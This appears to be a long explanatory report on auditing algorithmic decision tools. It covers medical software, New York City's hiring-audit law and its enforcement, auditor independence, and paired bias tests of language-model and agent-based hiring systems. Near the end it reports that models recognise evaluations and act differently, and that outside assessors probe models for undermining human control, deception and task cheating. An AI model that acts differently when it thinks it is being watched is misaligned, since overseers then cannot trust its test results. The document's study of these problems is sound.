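In 2022 Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported an error analysis of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The software was highly accurate overall but made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal. Its cut-off for identifying a fracture also performed differently on images from another hospital. The researchers advised against deploying the software based on its overall accuracy alone, and treated both problems as barriers to be resolved first.

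Overall accuracy can hide such a failure because the affected group is small. Suppose 1,000 patients have a fracture, and 20 of them also have Paget's disease. If the software misses 8 fractures among those 20 patients and 30 among the other 980, it misses 3.8% overall but 40% in the small group. Even with only 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval for that group is about 22% to 61%, so the higher miss rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

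An auditor who compared only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, could have missed the software's errors on patients with Paget's disease, which is not a protected characteristic. To find such patterns, the medical algorithmic audit, a method that Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in 2022, combines failure analysis with a search through the errors. Clinicians review the cases the software got wrong, look for what they have in common, and test any pattern on more patients.

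### Which stage produced the decisive finding

In Amsterdam, the decisive finding came from measuring error rates again during the pilot, when the model was handling real applications. An auditor who had finished before then would have had good reason to report that reweighting had worked. At DUO, the decisive finding came from comparing the score with the selections employees then made. Those selections were heavily skewed in 2019, but the score alone would have given an auditor little cause for concern.

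Measurement also mattered in the other two cases. Relman Colfax could show that approval rates differed, but its dispute with Upstart was about what the company should accept in return for a smaller gap. For the hip-fracture software, the useful step was breaking down the errors by a medical condition that no list of protected groups would have included. The main finding of the sepsis trials was about the audit framework.

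Documents often explained the result in these cases, though they did not settle any of them. DUO's work instructions showed how distance could count twice, and Amsterdam's records showed that its training files differed from ordinary applications. People affected by the systems, or their representatives, also raised concerns early. The Participation Council objected more than a year before Amsterdam's pilot, and DUO's critics were lawyers who had noticed a pattern among their clients.

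Four cases are too few to rank the stages, and organisations that let outsiders publish detailed results are probably atypical. Still, the auditors in both Dutch cases would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had stopped at the model's test results. An auditor with limited time should reserve some of it to examine recent decisions about real people.

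## Do audits required by law get done, and are the auditors independent?

DUO commissioned an audit of its own checks, and Amsterdam released its code after a public records request. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It was the first law anywhere to do so, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it.

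### What New York's law covers

An employer or employment agency in New York City may use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a covered tool narrowly. The software itself must determine, at least in part, which inputs matter or how much. The employer must also rely on its output alone, give the output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

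Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends partly on the employer's procedure. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and two interviews 30% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the first interview and 33% for the second, the law no longer covers it, although most candidates would probably get the same result.

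The audit consists of a few calculations. If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate" instead of the selection rate. This is the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. The auditor also reports how many candidates had no recorded sex or race, and may exclude from the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

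The scoring rate can miss a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview. Before the city adopted the rules, Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, warned that certain distributions of scores could make the measure misleading.

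A tool cannot fail the audit, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the rules' examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

Compared with a staged audit, the law covers little:

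| Stage | What the auditor or employer must report | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | The source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool | The tool's purpose, version and training data |
| **Risk identification** | Nothing, because the law fixes the groups in advance | Age, disability and pregnancy, among others |
| **Outcomes** | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios | Separate results for each job |
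| **Errors** | Nothing | Whether the tool rejects more good candidates from one group |
| **Human use** | Nothing | What recruiters do with the output |

Some auditors, including Lam and colleagues, add their own criteria to the legal minimum. An audit of the benefits tool that met only that minimum would report the gap in selection rates but miss the points for mismatched spelling, the wrong flags and the caseworkers' uneven overrides.

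### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study does not show how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private to reduce its legal risk. An outsider can't distinguish these cases. The study calls this "null compliance", because researchers can count employers that comply but not employers that don't.

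Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The law sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation at a time. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. Employers with poor results have the most reason to withhold them, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

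Later searches found more audits, but not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and estimate that about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer still uses the tool. Some employers or auditors also posted the new report at the old one's web address, so only people who had saved a copy could still see the earlier results.

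The law may have affected some employers that published nothing. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to audit or disclose the bias of human recruiters.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be consistent with an analysis of 13 reports from the earlier study, in which 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. A full audit has 23, of which three equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one below that level.

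A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

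Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, but the lower limit assumes they were all rejected and the upper limit assumes they were all selected.

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants had no recorded race or sex, so the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if the White selection rate stays the same.

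Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. But suppose the 250 missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, so that about 38 were Black. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77, still below the four-fifths threshold. Across the published audits, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios under the extreme assumption and for 28% under the milder one. Many of the published ratios therefore can't rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, though these figures don't show that so many tools actually breach it.

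Most reports used historical data from real candidates, but the data could come from several employers. The rules allow an employer to rely on pooled data if it contributes its own, even when it has enough for a separate audit. This can hide a gap, as can pooling different jobs, a problem Dunham (2026) describes to human resources managers in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. If an employer whose own ratio is 0.70 supplies a tenth of the data, and the tool selects men and women equally often at the vendor's other clients, the pooled ratio could be 0.97. The employer may publish that figure as the result for its tool.

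Gerchick and colleagues also found near-identical results in reports posted by different employers, apparently from the same underlying analysis. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published such results for tools sold by HireVue. Pooling data across employers is legal, so these reports may be legal too, but a job applicant at JetBlue could not tell how much of the audit concerned JetBlue.

About 16% of reports used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be about equal for every group whatever the real tool does, so such an audit doesn't test the tool for bias.

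In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the most-selected group is the denominator, as the rules require. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits, although employers must publish it. In 62%, they could not find which job the tool was used for, but the law does not require that information.

### How the city enforced the law

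New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

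The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison shows that the department overlooked problems in documents it had read. It doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

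The Comptroller's staff also called the city's public hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. These failures weaken the department's reply that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, because complaints were its main source of evidence.

Sources disagree about whether the department can act without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to start its own investigations. According to Timko and Schmidt's summary, the Comptroller's review found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaints process, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of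 tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, study why it received so few, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, so an employer that published nothing would still have faced little risk of enforcement.

That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, a week after a speech that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

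More staff and a stated priority do not show that enforcement has increased. *Auditing the Audits*, published in 2025, reported no known enforcement action under the law. DLA Piper and WilmerHale advise employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits, so all three firms have a commercial reason to tell employers that enforcement is about to tighten.

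### The legal position in December 2026

California has started by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

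Under that definition, the duty to have an audit would come from another state law, and an audit that no state law requires might not be covered. The governor's office calls the laws the nation's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York City's rules have defined an independent auditor since 2023, but they don't require auditors to register or show any qualification.

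The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk hiring and benefits tools begin on 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits of how they apply their content moderation policies.

US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2024 the Justice Department and other federal agencies declared in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that existing laws applied to automated systems, and warned that unrepresentative data, opaque models and careless use could lead to unlawful discrimination. By mid-2026 the Justice Department had concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, and the EEOC was moving to withdraw them.

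New York modelled its audit calculation on those guidelines, but the audits don't depend on them because the city wrote the formula into its own rules. The federal retreat might even remove one reason for employers to hide their results, since federal agencies are now less likely to use a low impact ratio against them, though private plaintiffs still could.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under New York's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has ever helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also may not be employed by the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a material financial interest in either. The definition allows the employer or vendor to choose and pay the auditor. On a plain reading, it also allows the auditor to do other work for the vendor soon after the audit ends.

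The vendor can also control the evidence used to audit its own product. In an example from the rules, an employer asks its vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data it has collected from several employers.

The pattern of published audits gives some cause for concern that payment influences results, though this is hard to prove in any particular case. One auditor reports whether a tool "passed" various standards, sometimes when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. Employers may not publish failures, so the auditor could be stricter than it appears. Three firms produced 56% of the reports, and in such a small market, losing one large vendor's business could matter a great deal to an auditor.

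No professional body sets a minimum standard for these audits. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports on interviews with auditors and other experts by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and its American partner Data & Society. (The report gives the number of people interviewed as both 15 and 17.) Groves found no agreed definition of an independent auditor and no clear standards for what auditors should do. Auditors said their greatest obstacle was getting data. Before the law took effect, a member of the public warned the city about the lack of standards in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. The commenter argued that auditors are an industry with their own economic interests, such as keeping large clients, and need rules as financial auditors do.

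Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge an auditor's work. New York's law requires employers to publish only a summary, so readers may never learn what data the auditor asked for but did not get. Contracts can allow more disclosure. The pymetrics auditors, for example, had the right to publish unfavourable results.

### Whether weak audits do harm

A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. New York's law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is free of racial and gender bias, though some news outlets reported that it would when it took effect. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version left out the number of applicants in each group and the number whose race or sex was unknown. Another auditor used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear".

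Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer, but reports two benefits. The law gave auditors a standard test, and some auditors said it had led companies to adopt broader safeguards. These auditors earn money from the law, so there is reason for some caution about their account. One interviewee, who helps companies prepare for audits, described the law as a poor first attempt that would improve later ones.

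Some people think voluntary audits achieve more than compulsory ones, and the cases already described offer some support. DUO, Upstart and pymetrics all agreed to examinations that produced far more detail than a typical New York audit. An organisation that volunteers has less reason to look for loopholes, and its staff can explain what the data mean. But organisations can also refuse, as Spain's Interior Ministry did when Eticas offered a free audit of VioGén, so voluntary audits are likely to miss those with the most to hide. It seems sensible to require a basic audit of everyone and encourage deeper cooperation as well.

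### Proposed remedies

**Registration and standards.** Groves recommends that governments set standards for auditors' work and create a way to oversee auditors. An oversight board could review a sample of audits each year and remove incompetent firms from the register. California has taken the first step with its register. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws, arguing that national and international standards are still developing and that a separate state regime could add to the confusion. OpenAI supported both laws.

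The trade association's objection has some merit, since a register can certify people only against standards that exist. But waiting for standards is also a problem, because companies already publish audits that anyone is allowed to carry out. A register also wouldn't make auditors independent, because those who depend on a vendor's fees would still have the same reason to please the vendor. A regulator could weaken that incentive by collecting the fees and assigning auditors itself, but it would need enough staff to do so competently.

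Groves wants laws to give auditors a clear right to the data they need, and regulators the power to inspect companies and demand documents. Some public bodies, including Australia's competition regulator and the Netherlands Court of Audit, can already audit certain algorithms but have rarely done so. New York's law is also weak because it places its duties on employers, while vendors often hold the data and the model. Groves says that the original proposal covered vendors, but that the city changed this after heavy lobbying by vendors and large employers.

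Gerchick and colleagues propose a public archive of audits. Employers would submit each audit to the regulator, which would publish it and keep the old versions. They also want audits to use a standard machine-readable format, include the tool's version number and the dates of the data, and test for more groups than the law now covers. An archive would have made it easy to spot that different employers had reported the same results, and would have shown which employers failed to renew their audits. It should cost far less than a team of inspectors.

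An archive of audits would still leave the problem of null compliance, where the absence of a posted audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law or didn't need an audit. The city could solve this by requiring every employer above a certain size to sign a yearly declaration of whether it uses software to score, rank or screen candidates and, if it considers the software exempt, why. A regulator could then check the declaration against the vendor's list of clients.

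**Hiring delays.** Employers have objected that such rules slow hiring. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and that waiting ten business days before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. Employers can now satisfy the rule by posting a general notice on their website once, well in advance, so the delay should mostly affect those introducing a new tool. The hospital's figures are also a reason to audit, because with about 29 applications for each position, screening software can reject thousands of people whom no recruiter considers.

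## Do the same stages work for language models and AI agents?

Suppose the city adds an assistant built on a language model. The research institute can audit it in the same order as the scoring tool, but most stages take more work. The scoring tool does one job and gives one kind of answer, while a language model can summarise an application for housing support, draft a letter to the applicant and write computer code for another customer. A laboratory trained the model, a vendor wrote the assistant's instructions, and caseworkers read its summary of each application before they decide whether to investigate.

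### What changes at each stage

The laboratory documents its model's training and general tests, but it can't document how often the model is wrong about housing claims because it did not build the model to assess them. The vendor has the instructions but may know little more about the model than the institute does, and the city decides which records the assistant can read. Diakopoulos points out that an auditor may therefore need access from both the developer and the deployer.

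A general-purpose model also has no single intended use on which to base a list of risks. Nobody can list every harm it might cause, so the institute has to limit the audit to how the city uses it. The institute has to ask caseworkers about this, because the contract may cover only summaries while some caseworkers ask the assistant whether an applicant seems honest.

Measurement is harder because the output is free text. Flags are easy to count, but one summary might describe an applicant as "frequently changing address" and another as "moving for seasonal work". The institute could have two readers who don't know the applicants' groups mark each summary as suspicious or neutral, and report how often the readers agree. A second language model could mark the summaries faster, but it might share the first model's bias, so people should check a sample.

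The same application can also produce different summaries on different runs. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, but some can remain even at zero. The institute should therefore submit each application several times.

An audit's results apply only to the combination of model version, instructions and data that the auditor tested. Laboratories release new models every few months, and a vendor can rewrite the instructions it gives a model in an afternoon. The institute can give the city a fixed set of test applications to rerun after each change.

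The study of human use changes the least of the stages. But a caseworker who reads a fluent summary may never open the file, and so may miss that the summary left out a payslip. The institute can plant omissions like this in test files, as it planted wrong scores for the older tool.

### Paired testing

Paired testing works even better on software than on landlords, because two copies of a résumé can be identical apart from the name, which the auditor changes to suggest a different race or sex. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés to a screening model, each under two names:

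| | Second name: interview | Second name: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First name: interview** | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| **First name: reject** | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| **Total** | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The selection rates are 50% and 48%, a gap of 2 points. The two-sample z-test gives 0.9, which is far from significant, but it assumes two separate sets of applicants, one of which might have been stronger by chance. Here both sets contain the same résumés.

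McNemar's test uses only the 60 résumés for which the decision changed. If the model favoured neither name, these changes should split about evenly, like 60 tosses of a coin. With b changes in favour of the first name and c in favour of the second, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 361 / 60, or about 6.0, which is still significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the bias is probably real but may be small.

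The impact ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But that rule concerns unequal effects, and a paired test checks for something closer to disparate treatment, because only the name could have biased the decisions.

Random variation can hide such a bias. If it changed another 100 decisions, 50 in each direction, the counts would be 90 and 70, and χ² would fall to 400 / 160 = 2.5. The auditor should submit some résumés twice under the same name to see how many decisions change anyway.

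A paired test can't detect bias that works through anything the auditor holds constant. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on a person's dialect alone, and another study in which the prose of résumés revealed applicants' identity even after their names were removed. A model could therefore treat two names equally and still disadvantage people because of how they write.

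### Which group do language models favour?

The largest recent paired test found that the direction of the bias had reversed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. Each model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

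The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It chose only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

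Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training first reversed the bias and then, at OpenAI, removed it. This is plausible, but the evidence for the older pattern comes from one model. The overall gaps also understate how often a name changed the decision. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, but it decided differently for the two names in 3,643 pairs (15%).

Other studies differ on which groups models favour. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that five models scoring about 361,000 résumés gave women higher scores than similar men but gave Black men lower scores. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also cites a study in which hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and a study of 750,000 prompts in which models favoured names typical of White women.

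An audit that only compares résumés with different names can miss an effect that having any name has on the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names as a control. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, than when it had none, while one version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher with a name of either gender.

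Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the design of an audit explains such disagreements. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three closed-weight (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). The requests concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 basic profiles in each field shown under names that suggested different races and sexes. The models rated candidates one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates side by side.

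None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To check whether they could detect bias, the researchers added artificial biases to the triage rankings. They recovered a large one almost exactly but could not reliably detect the smallest, so their result does not rule out small biases.

Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B. In the first, it favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points. In the second, the five models together showed a hiring gap of 0.2 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. Pooling the results may hide a gap in one model, and 12 profiles are a much narrower test than thousands of advertisements.

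The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Models ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 places higher on average, about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed White candidates first could mistake this order effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. A change of wording seemed to reverse the racial gap until they noticed that the groups had received different applications.

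### Why realistic context matters

Most of these tests used short, artificial prompts. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details to the prompts that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked with simple prompts, but it did not prevent this gap.

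An employer can't tell from a published study which group its own tool favours. The auditor should test the tool with the employer's actual instructions, job advertisements and cut-off, and change only the applicants' names.

Realistic material also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical profiles under names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When the models were then asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. That fell to 2% when the candidates' qualifications also varied. The equal rankings don't prove that the models had a hidden preference, because they also ranked candidates equally when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But a test with otherwise identical profiles provides almost no information about how a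 model would choose between real applicants.

The problem extends beyond hiring. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an experiment by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in which models answered slightly more cautiously, on average, when told that the user worked at an AI laboratory. In Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted accordingly, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites this figure from the company's system card and objects that the card doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

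### What system cards report on bias

A system card is the long report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. It developed from the two-page model card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on bias and integrity with three kinds of test. One checks whether the model gives equally good answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political positions. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on this test, with another Claude model grading the answers. A second kind checks whether the model refuses harmful requests about elections.

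Only the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) concerns demographic groups. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet new members of a book club, and the model has to say which of the two was forgetful. The text contains no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". Another version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100% of the unclear questions and 89.9% of the clear ones. Its mistakes on the clear questions leaned very slightly away from stereotypes.

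These are good results, but that section of the card includes no tests of decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and no selection or error rates by group. BBQ questions have a right answer, but a recruiter often chooses between several suitable candidates. A model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still favor the same name in 40 of the 60 résumés where the name mattered. Anthropic also ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor or employer would normally add.

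OpenAI also used the BBQ benchmark in its 2025 system card for GPT-5. A laboratory can't test every use of its models, but it could easily add a paired test on résumés. The institute could use a good BBQ score as background, but it would still have to test the city's assistant directly.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

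METR, which took no payment, estimated in its November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessors saw this evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

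Anthropic also has a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which will look for weaknesses in models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The paper acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. A joint investment of that size gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

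OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November 2026, and their tasks are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
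| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers during training |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot does not provide employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

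None of these four tasks covers whether a model treats protected groups differently. The external tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-5 covered similar topics, including autonomy, deception, laboratory work and cyberattacks. An employer therefore can't conclude that a model screens applicants fairly just because outside assessors have tested it.

Bias auditors could still copy some of the terms. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. However, it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

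Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise them.

### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, email or a calendar. An employer's recruitment agent might search for candidates, screen their profiles, send them questions, rank the replies and offer interviews. It isn't obvious which part of this an auditor should test:

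| Unit | What the auditor can find out | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | Whether a name changes one ranking | Small gaps that add up |
| **One complete task** | Who gets an interview in the end | Which step caused a gap |
| **The agent with its instructions, tools and memory** | How it behaves over many tasks | Whether staff correct its mistakes |
| **The organisation** | Who approves, monitors and stops its agents | How an agent treats a particular group |

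Testing each step separately can miss a disparity across the whole process. Suppose that at each of the recruitment agent's five steps, women who are still in the process pass at 95% of the rate of men. Each step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall impact ratio is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that clearing a model for yes-or-no decisions is no evidence about the rankings it might produce elsewhere in the same process.

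For hiring and benefits, the complete task seems the best main unit to audit, because it ends in the decision that affects the applicant. The auditor also needs a log of each step to find the cause of a disparity. Without one, the auditor might never learn about candidates whom the agent dropped at the search step, and recruiters can't override those rejections if they don't see them.

Paired testing of whole tasks is possible but awkward. An agent that remembers earlier candidates may recognise the second copy of a résumé, so each copy needs a fresh session. Two runs can also diverge early by chance, leaving the agent comparing different candidates in each, so the auditor needs to run each pair many times. An agent with access to email could contact real people. A sealed test environment prevents that but makes it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested.

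Assessors of more dangerous agents have moved towards auditing the organisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and assessed the companies rather than individual models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why: many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning.

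The same reasoning applies to a benefits office. If the city let an agent request documents, check records and hold payments, the institute would want to know who could stop the agent and how quickly. The institute would still have to count how many payments the agent held for each group, because good procedures do not guarantee equal treatment.
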